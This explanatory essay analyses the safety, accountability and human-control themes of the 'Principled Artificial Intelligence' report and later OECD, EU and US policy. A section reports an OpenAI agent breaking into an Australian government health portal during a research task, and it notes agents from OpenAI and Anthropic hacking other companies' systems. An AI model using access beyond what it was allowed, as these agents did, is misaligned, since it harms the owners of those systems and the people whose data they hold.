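# Safety, accountability and human control in the Principled Artificial Intelligence report by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues

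## How the report was made and what its percentages count

AI principles are public statements about how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence. Governments, companies, campaign groups and international bodies issued dozens of them between 2016 and 2019. In January 2020, five researchers at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society published *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison of 36 of these documents (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020). They sorted the contents into 47 principles and grouped those into eight themes: safety and security, accountability, human control of technology, fairness and non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and explainability, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values. They saw a growing consensus around these themes and called them a "normative core", meaning a possible shared basis for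 governing AI.

The three themes closest to AI safety are accountability (which appears in 97% of the documents), safety and security (81%), and human control of technology (69%). How much agreement these percentages show depends on which documents the researchers chose and what they counted as a mention.

Jessica Fjeld, the lead author, was then assistant director of the Cyberlaw Clinic at Harvard Law School. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, she recalled that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of a new set of AI principles every other day. She could see that some vocabulary recurred but could not tell how similar the documents were, and she wanted "some kind of yardstick".

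### Choosing and reading the documents

The researchers chose 36 sets of AI principles for variety and influence, rather than collecting every set or drawing a random sample. Fjeld said in June 2021 on *Convergence, Ep4*, a podcast episode from Harvard's Negotiation and Mediation Clinical Program, that the team made the set as diverse as it could by type of author, place and date, while favouring leading documents that readers were likely to know already. Governments wrote 13 of the 36, companies 8, multistakeholder groups (which include companies, campaigners and academics) 7, civil society 5 and intergovernmental organisations 3.

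To be included, a document also had to fit the team's definition of AI principles, which required a statement about how people ought to develop and deploy AI in general. This excluded texts that only describe or forecast the technology and texts about a single application, such as self-driving cars.

The researchers then read the documents themselves and marked each passage with the principle it expressed. They built up the list of principles as they read, fixed it after about twenty documents, and then sorted it into themes. Human readers work better here than a keyword search because documents can use different words for the same principle, or the same word for different ones, but the results depend on the readers' judgement. They also depend on when the list was fixed. If a principle first appeared in the thirtieth document, the researchers had to put it under an existing label or leave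 it uncounted, unless they reopened the list.

The report's eight themes were already in place in June 2019, when Hannah Hilligoss (2019) presented a draft in *Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project*. The draft covered 32 documents, with up to 80 data points on each, including the author, date, audience and geographical scope. According to Hilligoss, the project's opening question was whether the documents were wildly divergent or had enough in common to suggest that norms were emerging.

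### What the percentages count

A document counts towards a theme if it contains at least one of the theme's principles. A single sentence is enough, and a long chapter counts the same. The percentages correspond to 35 of the 36 documents for accountability, 29 for safety and security, and 25 for human control.

How many documents cover all three? The totals alone give only a range. Add them up and you get 89. A document that lacks one or more of the three themes contributes at most two to that sum, so if every document lacked something the sum could not pass 72. The 17 left over must come from documents that contribute a third:

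35 + 29 + 25 − 72 = 17

Between 17 and 25 documents (47% to 69% of the sample) therefore contain all three themes, so it is possible that fewer than half do. The number cannot exceed 25 because only 25 documents mention human control.

The three percentages do not rank the themes by how much the documents' writers care about them, because a theme with more principles is easier for a document to qualify for. Accountability has the highest percentage, but a document can qualify for it through any of ten principles, compared with four for safety and security and three for human control.

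A made-up case shows how strong the effect can be. If every principle had an independent 32% chance of appearing in any given document, a theme with *n* principles would appear in a share 1 − 0.68ⁿ of the documents. That is 98% for ten principles, 79% for four and 69% for three. The report's actual figures are 97%, 81% and 69%.

The match is partly luck, because some principles are far more common than others and a long document tends to include many of them at once, so their chances of appearing are not independent. But a gap of 28 percentage points between accountability and human control could arise even if every individual principle received the same attention in the documents.

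### Other surveys, other categories

At least two other surveys from the same period covered much of the same ground and found lower percentages. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) sorted the contents of 84 documents under eleven principles. The nearest to accountability is "responsibility", which they found in 60 documents (71%). Safety and security fall under "non-maleficence", the avoidance of harm, which they also found in 60. They had no category for human control; the closest, "freedom and autonomy", appeared in 34 documents (40%).

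Accountability falls from 97% in Fjeld's survey to 71% in Jobin's partly because the two teams categorized some principles differently. Jobin and colleagues put remedy, redress and the ability to challenge a decision under "justice and fairness", while Fjeld's team put appeals and remedies under accountability. A document whose only relevant passage gives people a right to appeal would therefore count toward accountability in Fjeld's survey and toward justice in Jobin's. Jobin's 40% for "freedom and autonomy" is hardly a measure of human control, because that category includes consent, choice and self-determination, which concern the people a system affects. A rule that an operator must be able to switch the system off does not obviously belong there.

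The two surveys also sampled different kinds of documents. Jobin and colleagues included a statement on AI in radiology, a paper on gender inclusion and a data protection authority's report on privacy. Texts like these have less reason to mention every topic than a general charter for AI does. Fjeld's team selected general statements, which are the most likely to cover every topic, and this raises all of its percentages. Fairness is a good check because both surveys have a category for it. Fjeld's team found it in all 36 of its documents, while Jobin and colleagues found justice and fairness in 68 of 84, and no principle that appeared in every document.

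*The Ethics of AI Ethics*, by the philosopher Thilo Hagendorff (2019), used a smaller sample of 21 guidelines (22 in the later journal version) and a stricter counting rule. Hagendorff left out documents with a purely national scope and most company policies. He counted an issue only if a guideline discussed it explicitly in at least a paragraph, except in guidelines so short that they contained only passing mentions. He found accountability in 17 guidelines, safety and cybersecurity in 15, and a combined category of human oversight, control and auditing in 12.

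| Survey | Documents | What counts as a mention | Nearest to accountability | Nearest to safety and security | Nearest to human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Any one principle in the theme | Accountability: 35 (97%) | Safety and security: 29 (81%) | Human control of technology: 25 (69%) |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Any reference under the heading | Responsibility: 60 (71%) | Non-maleficence: 60 (71%) | Freedom and autonomy: 34 (40%) |
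| Hagendorff | 21 | Explicit discussion, except in very short guidelines | Accountability: 17 (81%) | Safety, cybersecurity: 15 (71%) | Human oversight, control, auditing: 12 (57%) |

Hagendorff's numbers are probably better evidence than Fjeld's that human control was a less common demand than accountability. Fjeld's report divided accountability into ten principles and human control into three, while Hagendorff gave each issue a single row. He even put auditing, which Fjeld's team had filed under accountability, in the oversight row. Oversight still appeared in fewer documents, but the difference is only five, and his coding has weaknesses. He wrote that none of the guidelines discusses existential threats or the danger of a malevolent AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with human-level ability in all areas). Yet his sample contains the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017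 list of under 700 words, and one item calls for planning and mitigation against catastrophic or existential risks. Under his own rule for short guidelines, he should have counted that item.

A survey's choice of categories can reverse its findings about which institutions address a theme. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in an overview of several such surveys, summarised one in which governments mentioned accountability much less than other kinds of institution did. In Fjeld's sample, only one of the 36 documents lacks the accountability theme, so at least 12 of the 13 government documents have it. Both results can be right, because a government that never uses the word "accountability" may still ask for impact assessments or a new regulator, and Fjeld's team would count either one.

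### From counts to consensus

To get from these counts to an emerging consensus on AI, four things have to hold:

1. The 36 documents stand for the wider field.
2. Passages under the same label express the same demand.
3. Later documents cover more of the themes than earlier ones.
4. Wide coverage of a theme is a sign that a norm is emerging.

The researchers called their selection subjective and acknowledged that they had found no document from Africa that met their definition. Fjeld said on the podcast in 2021 that the team had been multilingual and had come from all over the world but had still found nothing from the continent, though it knew that the Kenyan government was working on a document. Many people were inclined to describe the conversation about AI's core values as maturing, and she worried that treating it as finished would shut out many of the people AI was likely to affect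 most. She saw AI mainly as a tool for efficiency, and thought that governments and companies look for efficiencies first in services to marginalised groups.

A larger sample does not remove the geographic skew. Jobin and colleagues had more than twice as many documents, but none from any single African or South American country, and 34 of their 84 came from the United States and the United Kingdom. At best, the report's percentages describe the prominent documents of the late 2010s. That makes them useful for judging what regulators were likely to be reading, but much weaker evidence of what the world agrees on.

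The sample also counts one set of principles twice. In 2019 the G20, a forum of large economies, adopted principles identical to those that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had issued shortly before, and the sample includes both. Removing one would change none of the three theme figures by more than three percentage points. But convergence means separate authors arriving at the same content, and here the G20 took over the OECD's text. The G20 includes China, Russia and India, which are not OECD members. Their governments' decision to sign up to an existing text is a reasonable sign that a norm is spreading, although it is not an independent observation of that norm.

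The claim about change over time has less support. Fjeld and colleagues observed that more recent documents tended to cover all eight themes, and took this as a sign that the conversation was beginning to converge. The observation may well be correct, but the text gives no figures for the trend, so readers can't check it. A simple test would be to count the themes in each document and compare the averages by year, ideally within each type of author, because a shift from short company lists to long government strategies would raise the average even if nobody's views changed. An increase in length alone could also raise it. The time span is short too, since 88% of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected appeared after 2016, which leaves about three years in which to see a trend.

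The researchers had answers to some of these objections. They never presented the eight themes as a finished agreement. In the abstract, they report a growing consensus and also hope to push a "fractured, global conversation" towards one, and they recorded differences in how each principle was interpreted. They also described principles as a starting place for governance, whose effect depends on the laws, policies and professional habits around them. In February 2020, Fjeld similarly spoke of convergence "around general themes" in the Berkman Klein Center's *Can AI Be Virtuous* (2020). These answers make the claim of consensus easier to defend, mostly by narrowing it to agreement on what the topics are.

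In January 2020 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, proposed that his company's AI principles could serve as a template for future laws, and Brad Smith of Microsoft made a similar case for his own company's. Fjeld replied in *Fast Company* with *Google and Microsoft shouldn't decide how technology is regulated*. She agreed that law grows out of social norms and that near-universal themes were a good place for regulators to begin, but wrote that relying on the dominant companies' versions of them was like "asking the fox for guidance on henhouse security procedures". She wanted regulators to use principles from a much wider range of authors as a map, but cautioned that "even a perfect map doesn't make the journey for you". On the podcast in 2021 she was somewhat more generous to Microsoft. She granted that a large company has an interest in rules it can help to shape, but thought its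 calls for regulation were partly sincere.

Her example of what the map leaves open was fairness, the only theme found in all 36 documents. Some of the documents forbid the use of biased data, which is hard to apply if, as she thought likely, no data are truly unbiased. Others call for more diverse development teams, and others want people to use AI to find and correct existing discrimination. A regulator who wrote "fairness" into law because of the 100% figure would still have to choose among these three different rules. Ienca and Vayena, who wrote the 84-document survey with a colleague, met the same problem when they mapped non-binding AI guidelines for the Council of Europe. They wrote that there was apparent agreement that AI should be ethical, but still debate about which requirements, technical standards and practices that would take (Ienca and Vayena, 2020).

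## Safety and security: working as intended and resisting attack

Fjeld's team put four principles under safety and security. Two of them are common and two are rare.

| Principle | Meaning | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Security | An AI system can resist outside threats, such as hacking | 24 (67%) |
| Safety | An AI system works as intended and avoids unintended harm | 22 (61%) |
| Predictability | An AI system's outputs follow consistently from its inputs | 4 (11%) |
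| Security by design | Developers build in protection against attack from the start | 3 (8%) |

The safety and security theme appears in 29 of the 36 documents (81%), more than any single principle within it. Seven of those 29 do not contain the safety principle, that AI should work as intended. That principle therefore appears in 22 documents (61%) and is missing from 14.

At least 17 documents contain both safety and security. The two principles appear in 22 and 24 documents, but only 29 documents belong to the theme, so the two groups must overlap:

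22 + 24 − 29 = 17

The overlap cannot exceed 22, the number of documents with the safety principle. Between 47% and 61% of the sample therefore asked for both.

The report says that 81% of the documents include this theme, which is 29 documents, but it also says "about three-quarters", which would be 27. The second figure may be left over from an earlier version, because the researchers were still rearranging their principles at a late stage. The 2019 draft, for example, put predictability under accountability. Moving it to safety and security could have added up to four documents to that theme, enough to explain the difference, though this is a guess.

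### Why the two are hard to separate

Principled Artificial Intelligence distinguishes safety from security by the source of the problem. If a hospital's diagnostic tool misreads scans from a new brand of scanner, that is a safety problem, but the same wrong diagnosis would be a security problem if someone had caused it by tampering with the scans.

Testing a system under the conditions it is likely to meet can make it safer. It does much less for security, because an attacker looks for the conditions the testers missed.

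Fjeld and colleagues noticed that the word "reliability" covers both safety and security. People can rely on a system only if it performs as intended and outsiders cannot compromise it. Microsoft, whose principles are among the company documents in the sample, puts reliability and safety under one heading. It wants systems to respond safely to unanticipated conditions and resist harmful manipulation.

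Other documents combine safety and security in one sentence. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) call for systems that are "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime", and the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls for systems that are "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". Each sentence meets the report's definitions of both principles. The wording is so similar that the OECD's drafters may have borrowed it, or both groups may have used a stock phrase. The two sentences are therefore weaker evidence of convergence than differently worded passages with the same content would be.

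### What the documents ask developers to do

Some of the demands under this theme are fairly concrete. Google's 2018 principles, also in the sample, commit the company to testing AI in constrained environments and monitoring it after release, though only "in appropriate cases". Other documents call for developers to share information about vulnerabilities, so that organisations can learn from attacks on others.

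Safe behaviour in unforeseen situations is harder to specify, because nobody can write a test for a situation they have not thought of. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission gave the most practical answer in its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. The group wanted AI systems to have a fallback plan for when something goes wrong. A system might switch from a statistical procedure, which relies on patterns learned from data, to fixed rules, or ask a human operator before continuing.

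A fallback plan works only if something triggers it, and a system that is confidently wrong will carry on unless a separate monitor catches the mistake. Switching to rules works best for narrow systems. An insurer could replace a model that sorts claims with a set of fixed thresholds, but an agent that does research or writes software has no obvious rule-based substitute. For such an agent, asking a human is the more realistic option.

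None of these texts sets a standard that a system could clearly fail. The OECD text rules out "unreasonable" safety risk but does not define how much risk is reasonable. The European group at least tied the necessary safety measures to the size of the risk, which depends on what the system can do. A regulator would still have to choose the tests and the pass mark.

### Where the report put catastrophic risk

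Many AI safety researchers worry most about highly capable systems that escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. The report places this concern under "consideration of long term effects", a principle in its professional responsibility theme, rather than under safety and security. Twelve documents (33%) contain that principle, but it also covers other distant effects of AI on society. The share that addresses catastrophic risk under that heading is therefore at most a third, and probably lower.

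The Future of Life Institute's list covers catastrophic or existential risks in its section on longer-term issues. That section also requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves.

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) came from a group led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They encourage continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), along with "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. They do not use the words "catastrophic" or "existential", and they require no specific precautions.

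Most official texts at the time offered even less. In June 2019, TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019) called the OECD's principles "bland" and credited the Beijing text with acknowledging the risks of general AI and superintelligence at all.

The report's grouping is defensible. The Asilomar and Beijing documents also separate the subjects. Asilomar lists its general safety item under "Ethics and Values", well before the longer-term issues. Beijing puts robustness and reliability under research and development, and the risks of superintelligence under governance. Funding research on a future technology is also a different activity from testing a product before release, and a single label for both would hide the difference.

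But the grouping fits poorly with the report's own definition of safety. An AI system that escapes its developers' control is not working as intended, and the harm it does is unintended, however large or distant it might be. The Asilomar demand about self-improving systems also uses the word "safety".

Moving these passages into the safety theme would not necessarily change its percentage much. Only the seven documents that lack all four existing principles could be added. The Asilomar and Beijing texts are not among them, since both already include principles on ordinary safety and security. The 81% could therefore have been the same if no author had mentioned catastrophe. The report's grouping fairly describes how people organised AI principles in 2019, but quoting the 81% as agreement about the dangers that concern AI safety researchers most would be a mistake.

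### An AI agent as the attacker

An incident in Australia shows another limit of the report's categories. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence, broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a government website with data from the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed public and non-public files. It was working on a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026).

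This was a safety failure for OpenAI, assuming nobody at the company intended the agent to break into a government website, and a security failure for the people running the portal, who were attacked from outside. The distinction still helps decide who has to repair what, because OpenAI has to change how its agents behave and the government has to close the hole in its website.

However, the report's security principle concerns an AI system's resistance to outside threats, so it does not cover the portal, where the AI system was the threat. An agent that no hacker can hijack could still break into other people's computers. Within the report's scheme, only the safety principle clearly applies to that. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* come closer to describing the problem, because they list the safety of the external environment separately from the safety and security of the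 AI system itself.

The incident also shows why disclosure matters, since a website's operator cannot fix a vulnerability it does not know about. OpenAI took months to tell the government. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported the prime minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that disclosure had taken "way too long". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later described emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

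### From the OECD's principle to European law

The OECD's 2019 safety principle had three parts. AI systems should function appropriately in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions. The organisations behind them should keep the systems' data and decisions traceable, so that people can analyse what a system did. They should also manage risks continuously, from design to operation.

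The OECD revised this text in May 2024. Systems should now pose no unreasonable "safety and/or security risks", whereas the 2019 version covered only safety risk. This small change makes the text fit the Medicare case better, because an agent that breaks into websites is a security risk to others even if it is well protected itself.

Under the revision, people should also be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD referred to "robust mechanisms and safeguards" when it announced the change, but the wording it adopted is softer, with mechanisms required "as appropriate". Another addition covers the integrity of information, in response to AI-generated falsehoods.

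Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation, compared the two versions of the OECD principles and counted three new provisions in total. The OECD also moved traceability and risk management from safety to accountability, while Fjeld's team had moved predictability from accountability to safety. The OECD kept both of its demands, but a survey that sorted passages by heading would record the OECD's move as a shift in priorities.

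The 2024 version of the OECD's safety principle recommends somewhat more than the 2019 version, but much of what it added was not new to the field. The European expert group had already proposed in 2019 that when a system has a problem, it should stop and ask a person. OECD recommendations are political commitments without legal force, and neither version of the safety principle mentions catastrophic risk.

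Governments had already addressed that risk in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which China, the EU, the US and others warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco (2024), in *AI Robustness, Security and Safety*, called the declaration "a rare display of international alignment".

The larger change came with the EU's AI Act of 2024. Its preamble recalls the expert group's non-binding principles, but the Act itself is binding law, and companies that break it face fines. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, apply to those that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to:

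- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to regulators without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

Testing and protection against attack were already common requests in 2019. The Act makes them legal duties and adds a regulator that can check whether companies comply. It also covers the most severe risks under the same rules as ordinary testing. The dangers listed in its preamble include offensive hacking, loss of control, models that copy themselves, and help with chemical and biological weapons. Self-copying models were on the Asilomar list in 2017, in the part that Fjeld's team would class under long-term effects.

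These duties bind only the developers of the most capable models, whereas most of the 2019 principles were meant for AI in general. The Act requires these developers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. But in a case like the Medicare breach, it does not separately require them to tell a website's owner that their agent has broken into the site.

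## Accountability: checks before use, checks during use and redress after harm

Safety rules need people to check that a system follows them and to answer for the harm when it doesn't. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* puts these demands under accountability, which has more principles than any other theme. The report arranges nine of the ten in three stages: design (before use), monitoring (during use) and redress (after harm). The tenth, accountability itself, falls outside these stages and covers documents that use the word "accountable" or "accountability".

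| Stage | Principle | Meaning | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accountability | The document uses the word | 25 (69%) |
| Design | Impact assessment | Organisations look for likely harms in advance and reduce them | 19 (53%) |
| Design | Verifiability and replicability | A system behaves the same way under the same conditions, and others can confirm this | 13 (36%) |
| Design | Environmental responsibility | People who build and use AI answer for its ecological effects | 6 (17%) |
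| Monitoring | Evaluation and auditing | People check systems and use the findings to improve them | 17 (47%) |
| Monitoring | Ability to appeal | People can challenge a decision that an AI system made about them | 8 (22%) |
| Monitoring | Monitoring body | An organisation oversees AI and sets standards for it | 6 (17%) |
| Redress | New regulations | Governments adopt new rules for AI | 19 (53%) |
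| Redress | Liability and legal responsibility | Someone answers in law for harm | 11 (31%) |
| Redress | Remedy for automated decisions | Victims of a harmful decision get compensation or another remedy | 4 (11%) |

Accountability appears as a theme in 35 of the 36 documents (97%), all except the one from Telefónica, a Spanish telecoms company. But ten of the 35 never use the word "accountable" or "accountability", and a document can count just by calling for new regulation, even if it assigns no duties to anyone who builds or uses AI.

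A document can qualify by containing any one of the ten principles, so a high total is unsurprising. The counts in the table add up to 128, an average of about 3.6 principles per document.

Redress gets the least attention of the three stages. Principled Artificial Intelligence places new regulations under redress, although a law can just as well require tests before release. Excluding new regulations leaves only liability, which appears in 11 documents, and remedies, which appear in 4. At most 15 of the 36 documents therefore include either one, and at least 21 include neither legal responsibility for harm nor remedies for its victims.

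### When nobody was careless

The documents that discuss liability disagree about whether existing law is enough. Microsoft would rely on negligence law, under which an injured person must show that someone failed to take reasonable care. India's national AI strategy of 2018 also prefers a negligence test to strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. It suggests protecting companies from liability if they took appropriate steps to design, test and monitor their product.

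The 2019 code of conduct from China's AI industry alliance calls for clearly defining the duties of everyone involved at each stage, from research to operation, so that people can quickly establish who is responsible for harm. The Montreal Declaration, which came out of a public consultation in Quebec, states that it is unreasonable to blame those who developed or used a system for harm if the system is reliable and people used it as intended.

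Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to read heart scans. The tool misses one serious case in a thousand, which is fewer than the hospital's doctors miss. A patient whose case it misses dies. The developer tested the tool properly and the hospital followed the instructions. Who, if anyone, should compensate the family?

Under the negligence approach of Microsoft and India, probably nobody would have to compensate the family, because everyone took reasonable care. The Montreal Declaration also clears the developer and the hospital of blame, but it leaves open whether an insurer or a public fund could still pay the family. The Chinese code would help the family find the right party to approach, but it doesn't settle whether that party owes them money.

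The Toronto Declaration, launched in 2018 by Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups, might lead to a different answer. It calls for governments to make clear who is legally responsible for decisions made with machine learning and to provide effective remedies. But it focuses mainly on discrimination, so the family would have a stronger case under it if the tool missed more heart disease in women than in men, even if its overall error rate was very low.

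### European liability law since 2019

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to settle part of the dispute. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made their cases easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement, and it did so later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

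A second reform, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, survived and was adopted in 2024. It treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old directive of 1985 still governs earlier ones. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

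This goes further than the negligence approach, but it might not help the family in the example. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A heart-scan tool may well pass that test if it outperforms doctors and its maker is open about its error rate. The family's best chance would be to show that this miss came from a flaw in the software rather than from the difficulty of reading scans.

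The directive also covers fewer kinds of harm than many of the 2019 documents. It applies to death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not to discrimination or purely financial loss. If an AI tool unfairly rejects a job applicant, the applicant has to seek redress under other laws.

### Who should do the checking

The documents put more weight on catching problems early, through impact assessments and audits, than on liability, which applies only after something has gone wrong. They differ on who should carry out these checks and what should follow from a bad result.

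Most of the demands for evaluation are meant to help an organisation find and fix faults. The strongest would end the use of a system that violates human rights. (Other documents would shut a system down if humans lost control of it.) The Toronto Declaration also addresses human rights before release, telling companies not to deploy a machine-learning system in a setting where the risk of violations is too high or impossible to mitigate.

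Unlike most of the principles in this theme, a duty to stop has a clear consequence. But somebody has to decide whether a violation has happened or a risk is too high, and a company judging its own product has a strong reason to conclude that the problem can be fixed.

Microsoft proposed internal review boards to give oversight and guidance. The Toronto Declaration calls for independent oversight, including by courts where necessary, and third-party audits of systems that pose a significant risk to human rights. Internal reviewers can see a product early and talk to the people who built it, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. Internal and independent oversight could operate together, but a company that adopts only internal review can still describe itself as accountable.

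### Mittelstadt's argument about principles

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that such principles would do much without stronger institutions behind them. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI development with medicine, where four broad principles have long guided ethical decisions: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The argument is that these principles work in medicine because of four conditions that AI development lacks:

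1. Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to act in the patient's interests. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and their companies' main duties are to shareholders.
2. Medicine has built up norms of good conduct over centuries and revised them after failures. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable history.
3. Medicine has proven ways to turn principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees and professional boards. The methods for doing this in software had mostly stayed in universities.
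4. Doctors can lose their licences and patients can sue them. Software developers generally need no licence, so a professional body that expels them can't stop them working.

Mittelstadt concluded that principles would probably achieve less in AI than in medicine, and that it was too early to celebrate a consensus that hides "deep political and normative disagreement". His proposed remedies included independent audits and licences for developers of high-risk systems.

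An obvious objection to the first premise is that hospitals and drug companies also need money. Mittelstadt replied that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to profit. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the first premise depend heavily on the fourth. If regulation keeps a drug company's conduct in line with patients' interests, it might do the same for an AI company, whether or not its staff share an aim with the public.

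The fourth premise has also dated the most. Europe had no general law on AI in 2019, but it now has the EU's AI Act, which is backed by fines. Mittelstadt allowed for this possibility, writing that the principled approach "could be deemed successful" if AI ethics led to a unified legal framework with clear duties towards users. The Act meets part of this condition, but it does not require developers to put users' interests first, as doctors must do for their patients.

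The second premise describes a young field, which can mature. Medicine's rules often followed scandals. The Nuremberg Code came after Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report came after the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Recent incidents could push AI developers toward similar rules. Mittelstadt expected this to be harder in AI, because developers may never see the effects of their decisions and can rarely trace a failure to one person.

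People have sometimes turned a general value into specific duties, which counts against the third premise. The Atlantic Council (2021) gives the example of informed consent in medicine. Respect for patients is vague, but a doctor who has to explain the risks of an operation and get the patient's permission knows what to do. The AI field could develop similar rules. Mittelstadt's more important point is that agreement on a general value does not justify any particular rule drawn from it, so people have to argue for each rule separately. The heart-scan case supports this point, since Microsoft and the Toronto Declaration's supporters can both endorse accountability and still disagree about what the family is owed.

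These criticisms apply more to companies that offered principles as a reason not to regulate than to Fjeld's team, who described principles only as a starting place for governance.

### Do codes and audits change what people do?

Research on professional codes mostly supports Mittelstadt. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of short ethical dilemmas. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body. The instruction had no observed effect on participants' decisions.

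The experiment measured answers to imaginary cases after a brief reminder, so it provides little evidence about a code that managers enforce every day. Mittelstadt cited a meta-analysis that found no discernible effect from merely having a code, but did find an effect where organisations built the code into their culture and actively enforced it.

Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, offered an explanation for the weak results. Codes of ethics list values but don't settle what an engineer should do when those values conflict. Engineers may then pick the value that suits them, or decide first and look for a justifying value afterwards. Gogoll and colleagues wanted development teams to discuss ethical questions as part of their ordinary work instead. This could help with design choices, such as whether a care robot needs to store video of its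 patients, but it would do little about the decision to build the robot, which managers have usually made already.

The results of an audit depend a lot on who controls it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and named the companies. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, and the other two companies in the first audit, IBM and Face++, had also improved. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, had an error rate of 31% for the same group.

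That is fairly good evidence that a public, independent audit can change a product, but it is not conclusive. Nobody had measured Amazon's software the first time, the three companies might have improved without the audit, and they knew which test they had failed.

New York City's experience with compulsory audits was much less encouraging. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 paper, *Null Compliance*, and found audit reports from only 18. The rest had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in hiring decisions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is exempt or ignoring the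 law.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House that made outside audits of the largest AI companies an explicit commitment in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company that signed the accord promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball described the approach as self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

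The accord combines an internal committee with an outside auditor, the two kinds of oversight that Microsoft and the Toronto Declaration had favoured. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’* that Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign, and that Amazon did not sign either.

American companies had made a similar promise in 2023, when seven of them gave the Biden administration voluntary commitments, some of which called for third-party oversight. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

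The 2026 accord had no deadlines at first either, but the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed them:

| By | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Engaged an outside auditor, set up its own safety monitoring team, and published a schedule for introducing technical controls |
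| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, had independent board members check whether it is keeping to the accord |

These dates make the promise easier to check than anything in the 2019 documents, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company can hire one a month before it must have the standards the auditor will presumably use. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the company happy. Financial auditors face the same conflict of interest, but they work under laws and professional regulators.

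The audits are also limited in scope. Auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This is close to the definition of safety in Fjeld's report. But a hiring tool can work as intended and still discriminate, and the Toronto Declaration calls for audits to cover that kind of harm too.

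The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Some members of Congress had already started drafting legislation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. Until Congress passes such a law, a company that misses the December deadline breaks a promise to the president but faces no penalty under the accord.

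## Human control of technology: intervening, reviewing and opting out

Human control concerns whether anyone can prevent or reverse an AI system's mistakes, while accountability determines who answers for them. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* groups three principles under the theme of human control, and they give different powers to different people.

| Principle | Who has the power | When they can use it | Documents |
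|---|---|---|---|
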